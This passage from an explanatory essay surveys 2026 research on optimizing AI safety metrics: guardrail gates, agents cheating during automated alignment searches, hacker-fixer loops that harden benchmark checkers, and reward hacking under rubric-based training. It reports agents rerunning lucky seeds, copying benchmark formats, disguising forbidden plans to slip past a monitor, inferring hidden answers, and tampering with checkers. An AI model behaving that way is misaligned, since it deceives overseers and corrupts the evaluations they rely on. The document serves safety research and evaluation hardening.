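Two of the added gates also measure less than their names suggest. A model that recognizes a test without showing it will pass the test-awareness gate. The over-refusal ratings come from the same adversarial conversations as the safety scores, so they are weak evidence of how the model treats ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe. Anthropic mentions political bias as a failure the study didn't measure, and adds that some failures are too rare or too recent to have a benchmark.

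*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the related concern that optimization pressure concentrates agents' mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. The same applies to gates, which remove the faults they can detect, so any faults left in the accepted submissions are ones they can't detect.

A developer could estimate how much the gates miss by examining a random sample of accepted submissions. If reviewers looked closely at 60 and found nothing wrong, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all accepted submissions had a fault they would recognize. The highest-scoring submission would need a separate examination because it is more likely than a typical one to have exploited something.

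### How much damage each gate can detect

Even an attribute on the guardrail list may have little protection. The winning method lowered the model's IFEval score in all ten main runs. In five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points, yet every winner passed the gate.

The gate rejects a method only if the new model's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the original model's. It uses 200 prompts from IFEval. If the original model follows the instructions in 70% of them, its interval runs from about 64% to 76%. A trained model that follows them in 58% has an interval from about 51% to 65%, which overlaps, so it passes. Chen and colleagues calculate that a drop must exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to fail, and they say the gate rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged. Catching a five-point drop by the same rule would have required about 1,300 prompts.

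None of the ten drops is convincing by itself, but together they are hard to attribute to chance. If training had no effect and the runs were independent, all ten scores would fall about one time in a thousand. The true probability is higher because several runs started from the same model and all used the same prompts, but a real decline is still the more likely explanation. The decline was also fairly specific. MMLU scores held steady or rose in eight runs, and GSM8K scores did so in seven, although the winner for reward hacking lost 10 points on GSM8K.

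The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) described the methods as "preserving general capability". In the revised version, Chen, Wen and Kirchner changed this to "largely preserving" and dropped the word "reliably" from the title.

The over-refusal gate has a similar limit. Both winners of the joint searches refused a little more than the models they started from, with average ratings of 1.047 compared with 1.011 on the 32B model and 1.015 compared with 1.002 on the 72B model. Both only just passed, and the gate rejected a 72B submission that averaged 1.034, a slightly smaller increase than the 32B winner's. The number of guardrails is therefore a poor measure of what they cover, because seven guardrails that detect only large losses still allow a moderate loss on each of the seven metrics.

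### Training against a single benchmark

The number of safety benchmarks in the score also mattered. Chen and colleagues tested this by having a team of agents working on prompt injection try to raise the score on only one benchmark. They then tried the winning method on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Used in the search | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | No | −11.9% |
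| Tensor Trust, hijacking | No | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |

The method failed on both parts of Tensor Trust and made the model worse on one of them. But on InjecAgent, which tests models that use tools, it did almost as well as on the benchmark it trained for. InjecAgent is the held-out benchmark for prompt injection in the main experiment, so a developer who relied on it alone would have concluded that the method worked in general.

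A larger test on jailbreaks used three teams of eight agents, with each team scored on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. When the researchers ran each team's winner on the three scores it hadn't trained for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero, with one score rising and two falling.

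One of the three scores in that average was the share of harmless prompts the model answers, as Chen and colleagues explain in the blog version of the study. An average near zero could therefore include some real progress against jailbreaks, offset by more refusals of harmless requests. But two scores fell for each winner, and only one of them can be the harmless-prompt score, so each winner also did worse on at least one unfamiliar jailbreak benchmark.

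The over-refusal gate these teams had to pass made a large difference. On HarmBench, the methods that failed it had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One model that failed answered only 6% of harmless prompts, although the gate required 58%.

The counterweight blocked the easiest exploit, but the winners still didn't generalize. They relied on the next easiest strategy, a fix that suited one benchmark's style of attack. Arbital's story about the nearest unblocked strategy predicts this kind of substitution, although the new strategy was much less harmful than the one it replaced. No guardrail on side effects would catch it, because a narrow fix needn't damage anything. Catching it takes more benchmarks for the same failure, and Chen and colleagues recommend using as many as possible, since it is hard to foresee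 which ones will lead to general improvements. A short list of guardrails may be enough to limit side effects, but only if the score covers the target behaviour broadly.

### What hidden tests and audits add

In the main experiment, each failure had a held-out benchmark, with its data stored under an operating system account that the agents couldn't read. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the original model on the held-out benchmark, which is strong evidence that the methods did more than fit the benchmarks used in the score.

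Each held-out benchmark had to test the same mechanism as its training counterpart in a different setting. For deception, that meant testing lying under pressure but not lying on instruction, which Chen and colleagues consider a separate mechanism. For power seeking, it meant using new games from the same collection of text adventures. Such a test can show that an improvement extends beyond particular prompts, but because it measures the same failure, it can't show whether the improvement damaged something else.

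The Petri audits tested models further from the training material, because the auditing model invents new scenarios and can continue a conversation for several turns. The winning methods made models safer than before on almost every failure and conversation length. The audits were also a cleaner test than the held-out benchmark, which the researchers had used to choose which of the leading methods to audit. But one Claude model acted as both auditor and judge, and another had designed the methods. If the two have similar blind spots, an audit could miss the same faults that the designing model missed. The audits in the main runs also focused on the failure that each method was meant to fix.

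For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Lower scores are safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For prompt injection, the middle method on the leaderboard achieved 6.2 of the 6.6 points of improvement. For deception, the winner did no better than the middle method, although the difference was within the margin of error. A method near the bottom did worse than no training, even though it had a positive score and passed the gates.

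Optimization seems to have kept raising the score after the benefit ran out. It had not yet done harm, since neither winner was clearly worse than the middle method. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn in half an hour of training, or that the gains may have continued too slowly to detect. Testing four methods for each of two failures isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

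If the flattening is real, it strengthens the case for limiting the search. A developer who picked at random from the top half of the leaderboard, much as a quantilizer would, might lose very little safety. She would also be less likely to pick the method that best exploited the benchmarks.

The two joint searches lacked this independent check, because Petri supplied the score that the agents were trying to raise. A third search also lacked it. In that search, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could create training data but not new training methods, and gates rejected any solution that made one of the ten failures significantly worse or increased over-refusal or test awareness. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best solution closed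 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own alignment procedure. The agent may have found a remarkably efficient method, or much of Anthropic's training may serve purposes that the ten scores don't measure, or both may be partly true. In the second case, a model could score nearly as well while lacking much of what the full training provides. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten failures and doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole.

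### Cheating by the agents

Metrics measure the trained model, but an agent can also break the rules of the search. Chen and colleagues expected some cheating, partly because agents had cheated in the weak-to-strong experiment by Wen and colleagues, so after each run a monitor read the full record of the agents' work, including their reasoning. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%.

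In 26 of these cases, an agent submitted the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it created training data that imitated a benchmark's format. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor that approved proposals. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None of the 39 became a reported result.

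One of the agents that imitated a benchmark copied the format of IFEval, which was a guardrail and not part of the safety score. The agent planned to describe its exercises as generic so that the monitor wouldn't object. If it had succeeded, IFEval would have become a less informative guardrail for that method, because the model would have trained on exercises in the same format. Another metric might not have revealed this, but someone reading the agent's reasoning could have noticed it.

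The low rate is encouraging, but it includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and the monitor relied heavily on agents reasoning openly about what they were doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

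In a discussion of *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a commenter suggests avoiding the problem by choosing tasks with an exact test of success. For instance, an agent could write code that a separate program checks against a formal specification. Any solution that passed would be real, provided the specification was right. That could work for parts of safety research that people can state mathematically, but nobody has a formal specification of a helpful reply.

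## Whether patching after each exploit runs out of exploits

Developers who lack an exact test of what they want usually start with an imperfect benchmark, training environment or grading rubric and repair it whenever an agent exploits it. If a test has a limited number of exploits, the repairs should eventually remove them all. But if each patch leaves another exploit nearby that works just as well, as in Arbital's account of the nearest unblocked strategy, the patching will never end. In 2026, several teams repeatedly patched tests and measured what agents could still exploit.

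### Four exploits that nobody predicted

In the weak-to-strong experiment that Wen and colleagues published in April 2026, AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Anthropic explains that the weak model stands in for humans and the strong one for future AI systems much smarter than they are. The target metric was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

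PGR = (trained model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

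The researchers had tried to block exploits in advance. They removed the correct answers from the agents' computers and did the scoring on a separate server. In a coding task, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone would give nothing away. The agents still found four kinds of exploit:

- They noticed patterns in the data that gave away answers without any help from the weak model.
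- They trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result.
- They worked out some of the hidden test answers from changes in their score.
- They ran the programs in the coding task to see which ones worked, although the point was to learn from the weak model's labels.

None of the researchers had predicted any of these. They patched the environment, and the agents found new exploits.

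Two common safeguards were also only partly effective. A cap on submissions worked only when it was set at around ten. Out-of-distribution tests, which use data from a different source or of a different difficulty, missed some exploits. In the maths and coding tasks, methods that relied on patterns in the data also did well on these tests, presumably because the same patterns appeared in the test data. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying each method on entirely new datasets, and Anthropic's later study of ten failures kept separate benchmarks for that purpose.

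Much of the progress was probably real. The researchers ran the main search on the chat task because it was harder to exploit than the other two, and the best method also worked on maths and coding. But when they took a method that had scored a PGR of 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't get a strong enough signal out of the base model, and that a better attempt might work.

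### Automating the attacker and the repairer

Wen and colleagues don't report how many exploits were found after each patch, so we can't tell from their experiment whether fewer remained. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the patching and measured its effects after each round. Their benchmarks use a program called a verifier, or checker, to decide whether an agent has completed a computing task. Passing the checker is the target metric, and each check added after an exploit is a guardrail that acts as a gate.

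The method uses three AI agents. An attacker gets three tries at passing the checker without doing the task. If it succeeds, a repairer edits the checker to block that exploit, and a solver then attempts the task honestly. The edit stays only if the solver passes. The attacker then starts on the new checker. The process ends after ten rounds of attack, or earlier if the attacker fails three times in a row.

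Zhong and colleagues let the attacker read the checker's code, which the agents that the checker was meant to stop wouldn't be able to do. They also let repairers working on different tasks share patches. Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, did the attacking and repairing, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then tested the results. In some tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro received a description of an already published exploit, and in others it had to find its own.

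| Share of attempts that passed | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest work | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics chips. The tasks that Zhong and colleagues used differ only in the calculation, and the same checker compares each program's output with a reference and times the program. A patch from any task therefore helps with all the others. Zhong and colleagues ran their tests on the first task, whose final checker contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from the first task itself.

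Terminal Bench covers many kinds of command-line work, and each task has its own tests. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects exploits from this and similar benchmarks. It notes that exploits specific to one task are harder to patch than flaws in shared code. A single task can also have several unrelated exploits. Agents found three separate ways to fake the virtual display that one task required. After all the patching, 92% of the Terminal Bench tasks were still vulnerable to at least one of the eight known exploits.

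Some tasks can't be repaired by adding checks on the result. One requires an agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. In the test environment, ordinary deletion leaves the same visible result, so checking that result can't show whether the agent overwrote the file. The only fix is to rebuild the environment so that the difference can be measured.

### Fifteen rounds of patches

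Later in the year, an overlapping team improved the method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). They first move the checker into a separate environment that the agent can't alter, and give it only the files the task calls for. Attacks and repairs then run for up to 15 rounds. Each patch must pass a review, a replay of earlier honest solutions and a new honest attempt.

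The weaker model GPT-5.6-Luna did the patching, and Claude Opus 5 was one of three stronger models that tested the results. The table gives Opus 5's success rates per attempt on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| Stage | Attacks without hints | Known exploits | Attacks after reading the checker | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original checker | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolated, no patches | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
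| 2 rounds | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| 5 rounds | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| 10 rounds | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The success rate of attacks without hints had nearly levelled off by the fifth round. It fell only one point over the next ten rounds, while the rate for attackers who had read the checker fell almost ten points. The later patches therefore mostly blocked exploits that an attacker would need the code to find. At the pace of the last five rounds, the rate for attackers who had read the checker would take about 80 more rounds to reach zero, and the decline was slowing.

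With three attempts per task and access to the checker's code, Opus 5 could still exploit 72% of the tasks after the last round. Zeng and colleagues had selected tasks that their weaker model could both solve and exploit, so these figures don't describe Terminal Bench as a whole.

The results support opposite conclusions about patching depending on how much the attacker knows. An agent that takes a test once, without seeing the checker, is like the attacker without hints. An automated safety researcher works against the same metrics for days and often knows what they are. In the experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, one agent copied the format of a guardrail benchmark into its training data. For the guardrails such a researcher faces, 63% may be a better guide than 12%.

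Zeng and colleagues also ran their method on 53 KernelBench tasks. By the end, Opus 5 never managed to exploit the checker, whether it had no hints or was given known exploits. But when it could read the checker, it still succeeded in 81% of attempts, down from 98%.

Repeated patching worked better than a single large repair. Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated checker and had the repairer fix them all at once. Opus 5, which could read the repaired checker, still succeeded in 83.3% of its attacks, compared with 76.8% after only two rounds of repeated patching. Skipping the checks that protect honest work lowered the single repair's rate to 72.5%, but honest work then passed only 83% of the time.

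Repeated patching helps because some exploits become visible only after a patch. In a task about fixing a scientific software library, the single repair added new tests but left them dependent on a tool that the agent could tamper with. An attacker facing the repaired version found that weakness, and a later patch removed it. However, the full method cost about $153 for 105 tasks and the single repair about $25, so extra spending may explain part of the gap in their results.

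### When the attacker stops finding exploits

A developer might reasonably stop patching once an attacker finds no more exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the developers of the language model MiMo repeatedly attacked and repaired their training environments until their attacking agent found no exploit in any of them.

Zhong and colleagues' results show that an attacker can run out of exploits while the checker is still exploitable. In one version of their experiment, the attacker couldn't read the checker and repairers didn't share patches. This attacker ran out of exploits on the first KernelBench task after two rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 then attacked the patched checker and succeeded exactly as often as it had against the original, in 44% of attempts with known exploits and 61% without hints.

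Three failures are also weak evidence that the same attacker will keep failing. An attacker with a 30% chance of success on each independent try will fail three times in a row about a third of the time. A developer would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate was below 1%. Zeng and colleagues label a checker "robust" after three failures but call this "an empirical stopping outcome rather than a security guarantee". The checker for one KernelBench task received the label after five patches, and Opus 5 then beat it by doing the calculation where the timer didn't measure it.

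Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for frequent proxy updates assumes that people see the whole state of the world at every update, so it doesn't apply to someone patching a checker, who sees only the exploits that an attacker happened to find.

A stronger attacker may keep finding new exploits even after the known ones stop working. In the main KernelBench experiment, the success rate of known exploits reached zero by the eighth round and stayed there. But the attacker that could read the code kept finding new exploits, including in rounds when repairers only exchanged patches, until the experiment ended after 14 rounds.

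*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest run of patches. The researchers trained a model to score highly under simulated laws based on real regulations, such as those for drug patents and credit cards. Whenever the model found a loophole, the system added a rule against it and showed the model the growing list. They ran this for 100 rounds in five environments. In most of them, the best score came early, but the number of loopholes kept growing to the end. Later strategies often used the same mechanism as earlier ones while complying with the wording of the patches.

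Heavier penalties didn't solve the problem either. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the score by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones. An AI model simulated the effects of each strategy and judged which loopholes matched the historical ones, so the results may not carry over to real institutions.

Exploit discovery can therefore continue after exploits have stopped scoring higher than honest work. This does no harm to a developer who adopts only the highest-scoring solution, as long as honest work outscores every remaining exploit.

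### Isolating the checker

Terminal Bench and KernelBench show that patching is more effective when tasks share a checker. Whether an agent can interfere with that checker matters at least as much. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor to look for exploits in ten popular benchmarks. The auditor could get a nearly perfect score on nine of them without solving a single task.

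They then had a coding agent patch each benchmark. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when the auditor tried again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. After up to three rounds of patches, the share was below 10% on those four and zero on two of them. These four benchmarks already kept the agent well away from the checker. On some of the others, the agent and checker ran in the same environment, and blocking one kind of interference left many more. Since the same auditor guided the patches and measured the results, a different attacker might be able to exploit more tasks on the four benchmarks that improved most.

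Zeng and colleagues tested isolation and patching separately. The table again shows Opus 5's success rate per attempt on Terminal Bench.

| Defence | Known exploits | Attacks without hints | Attacks after reading the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| 15 rounds of patches | 82.0% | 33.3% | 92.8% |
| Isolation | 18.3% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Both | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Isolation alone did slightly better than 15 rounds of patches against attacks without hints, and far better against known exploits. All eight known exploits involve tampering with the tools or files the checker relies on. A patch blocks one form of tampering, while isolation blocks nearly all of them, including forms nobody has thought of. This supports the view that developers should limit what an agent can do instead of listing forbidden actions.

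Neither isolation nor patching did much alone against an attacker that had read the code, but together they lowered its success rate by 36 points. The attacker needs only one working exploit. It can tamper with the checker if there is no isolation, or submit fake results that satisfy a weak test if there are no patches.

Isolation can't make a weak test measure the right thing. Wen and colleagues had already put their scoring on a separate server, but all four kinds of exploit still worked because none of them required altering it. A model that gives empty replies wouldn't need to tamper with anything either. For safety metrics, isolation matters more when agents can reach the test data or the scoring program, and less when the metric leaves out something people value.

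### Patches that reject honest work

A repairer's job is to block exploits, and the easiest way to do that is to reject everything, which is a version of the refusal problem. The honest solver is a guardrail against this, so the quality of the patches depends largely on the quality of the solver.

On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved time by using one reference solution in place of an AI solver. That solution never used the standard method of submitting custom code, although the task instructions demonstrated it. When the repairer blocked that method along with the exploits, the reference solution still passed. In the eleventh round the repairer tried the method, found that it failed, and narrowed the patch. But over the next two rounds it copied the broad patch back in from other tasks, where no repairer had tried the method. The final checker stopped every attack but also rejected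 every honest program in the tests.

The researchers then showed the repairer an honest program that had failed the checker and had it relax the patches responsible. Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest programs went from never passing to passing 98% of the time, and no attack succeeded. The zero in the researchers' headline result comes from this relaxed checker.

The relaxation also explains why the success rate of known exploits didn't fall steadily. It fell from 62% to 17% after two rounds, rose to 41% after five and dropped to zero by the eighth. The researchers measured these rates with checkers they had relaxed in the same way. Before that change, the checker from the fifth round let through only 5% of known exploits, largely because it rejected almost everything, including all honest work.

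Terminal Bench had an AI solver, but the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%. In a task about debugging a statistical model, a new check compared the agent's calculations with a reference. It caught programs that faked a successful result but also rejected honest ones that used a slightly different, legitimate objective.

The additional checks in Zeng and colleagues' method largely prevented this. After 15 rounds, honest work by Opus 5 passed 91.2% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the researchers removed all the checks on patches. Without those checks, its attacks after reading the code succeeded 57.5% of the time instead of 63.1%, so the patches looked better at stopping exploits even though they rejected far more honest work. In one task, a patch accepted all 11 previously collected honest solutions but excluded a file that none of them had needed. A new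 honest solution failed because it needed that file, and the repairer then corrected the patch.

Rejecting honest work may also lead to more exploits. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted detectable exploits in word and puzzle games and made the games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most of the five models they tested cheated more as the difficulty rose. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't end it. A patch that makes honest work harder could therefore push agents towards the remaining exploits.

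Even the labels that start a repair can be wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined an AI attacker that had to write incorrect code to pass a task's tests. When the attacker hadn't seen the correct solution, 28 of its 91 successful "exploits" (31%) were actually the correct solution, compared with 4% when it had seen it. A repairer that trusted the first set of labels would try to block correct answers.

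### How many tasks had exploits to begin with

The progress of patching is hard to judge without knowing how many tasks were exploitable at the start, and the published counts differ.

| Count | Exploitable tasks | Tasks examined | Exploitable in Terminal Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 323 (16%) | 1,968 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 409 (22%) | 1,860 | 47 of 89 |

Both studies report the same 3,632 successful attacks by the same three models. Bercovich and colleagues also report these attacks and count 331 exploitable tasks. The first two studies agree on 238 tasks from one benchmark, SETA, and their counts differ only on the other four benchmarks, which overlap. The difference must therefore come from how they counted tasks, not from new attacks, but neither study explains the change.

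Wang and colleagues' auditor found a way to exploit nearly every task in Terminal Bench because it attacked a weakness that all the tasks shared. The two smaller counts come from attackers who attacked each task separately and couldn't see the checker.

This makes manual patching hard to assess. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) mentions that a later release, Terminal Bench 2.1, revises 28 of the 89 tasks after community review. That is more than twice the lower count of exploitable tasks, a little over half the higher count, and less than a third of the total if a shared weakness puts every task at risk.

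### Learning a general rule from the patches

Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it from breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, so she forbids that too. She could go on to forbid every colour, but it would be better if the robot worked out from the first few patches that it shouldn't break vases at all. With enough varied examples, an AI system might infer restrictions that don't resemble any of its patches. A short list of guardrails could then cover many failures.

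Different rules can fit the same patches. A robot might learn not to break things people value, or not to break anything while its owner is watching. Both rules fit every patch, because the owner can only forbid what she has noticed. A system that learned the second rule would become harder to correct with each patch.

The experiments offer some evidence that fixes transfer. On KernelBench, patches written for other tasks blocked every tested attack on the first task. They also held against models stronger than the one that wrote them. But the tasks all used the same checker, so the results don't show that the patches would transfer to a different one.

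Transfer was less reliable on Terminal Bench. In one version of the experiment, repairers shared patches but the attacker couldn't read the checker. The success rate of attacks without hints fell from 42% to 22%, but the rate for known exploits rose from 52% to 56%. When the researchers excluded attempts that an AI judge considered honest, the increase was about eight points and unlikely to be chance. They suggest that the patches added code that the known exploits could use and left the original weakness open.

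Isolation comes closer to a general rule. Many of the individual patches forbid the agent from interfering with one particular part of the checker, and isolation replaces them with a single restriction on interfering with any of it. Zeng and colleagues didn't give their system the list of known exploits, yet isolation stopped most of them. But researchers designed that restriction, and AI repairers working on their own often stay close to the example they were given. Liu and colleagues found that many of the repairers' patches addressed the visible form of a loophole and left its mechanism intact.

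The model in their experiment could see the full list of rules, including the patches, and could have inferred their purpose. Instead, it learned to write strategies that followed the wording but defeated the purpose, because its training rewarded them. Roth and colleagues found something similar in games with a persistent memory, where a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

Neither study trained a model to infer the patches' purpose, so the idea remains largely untested. A more direct test would train a model on half of a long list of patches and check whether it avoided the exploits the other half was meant to block. To rule out the robot's second rule, researchers would also have to check how the model behaved when it had good reason to think nobody would notice.

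## What happens when a guardrail is itself optimized

Nobody can write a program to check answers to most open questions, such as what a parent should do about a newborn's fever. Instead, developers often list what a good answer should contain and have a language model judge answers against the list. In *rubric-based reinforcement learning*, they use these judgments as the reward for training another model. A criterion such as "makes no false claims" would normally be a guardrail, but here it is also a target, because the model earns reward for meeting it. The method therefore directly tests whether longer lists help when a model is trained to meet every item.

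### How a list becomes a reward

A *rubric* is an explicit list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational testing and describe how AI developers first used rubrics to evaluate models and later to train them. Usually, a judge model gives each criterion k a verdict sₖ of 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

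R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose the rubric for the newborn's fever gives 5 points for telling the parent to seek urgent care, and 2 points each for mentioning fluids, light clothing and how to take a temperature. An answer with only the urgent advice scores 5/11, or 0.45, while an answer with everything else scores 6/11, or 0.55. The training algorithm samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely, so it would train the model to leave out the urgent advice.

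### When the judge gives credit by mistake

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of training with long rubrics, which averaged about 26 criteria per prompt in a sample of 500 prompts. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical or science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models graded the same answers by the same criteria, but training never used the panel's verdicts.

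Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
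| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Before training, only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts gave credit that the panel refused. Training reinforces whatever gains credit, so it exposes a judge's mistakes far more often than a random sample of answers would. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

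Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations graded on criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% in 200 steps, then fell to 27.7% by step 450 even though its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and kept nearly all of that gain.

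The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in similar numbers. They gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for a point the answer merely implied, or for something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion required. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but in nearly the same proportions.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested how much a judge's credit depends on what the answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70%. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation, and the criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

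### When the answer meets the criteria and is still worse

A better judge solved only part of the problem. Using the rubric, the panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. When Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three panel members compare the answers without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The table shows the panel's average ratings on a 1-to-7 scale.

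| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was on criteria that require something to be absent, such as a false statement. Training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 28% to 43%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 52% to 50%. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they found a correlation and didn't test whether rebalancing the rubric would prevent the decline.

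### What another criterion can repair

Adding a criterion can fix an omission if someone thinks of it, the judge can check it, and it carries enough weight. The medical rubrics already had criteria against false statements, but these carried only 3.6% of the weight. The share of these criteria that answers met rose slightly, from 36% to 39%, while the answers' ratings for factual correctness fell by almost a point.

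Adding another criterion usually can't fix a judge's mistake, because the same judge will grade the new criterion and can make the same kind of mistake. A better judge or clearer wording can help. In the stent example, the judge is less likely to make the error if the criterion says "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location." Fan and Yoon point out that changing the weight of the vague version would not help.

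Even a well-worded criterion can fail if a model that misses it can make up the lost reward elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this in medicine by editing a model's answers before any training and measuring how the reward changes. Naming one more medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

They then trained models with the same criteria but different ways of combining them. The untrained model scored 54.1 on a set of physicians' criteria that training never used. Training on a weighted sum cut this to 26.0, although the model's score on the usual kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Changing the weights didn't help. The score on the physicians' criteria rose to 34.9 when the researchers grouped the same training criteria and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group.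 Their full method also rewrote each group and added a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model, because a model could make up for failing one group by passing another.

A gate stops extra material from compensating for failure on the criteria it covers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. It also replaces the judge with an exact check wherever possible. A language model extracts a value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program compares them. Both measures still depend on someone listing the right criteria.

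### Adding criteria during training

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, extend the list while the model trains. Their model answers research questions by searching for sources and writing a report with citations. The reward is

S = Σ wₖJₖ / (sum of the positive weights),

where the judge's verdict Jₖ can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and criteria with negative weights lower the score.

At each step, GPT-4.1 reads several of the model's answers to the same question, along with the current criteria. It writes positive criteria for strengths the list doesn't cover and negative ones for bad behaviors. For example, a model can improve its citation score by copying its sources word for word, and a new negative criterion can penalize that.

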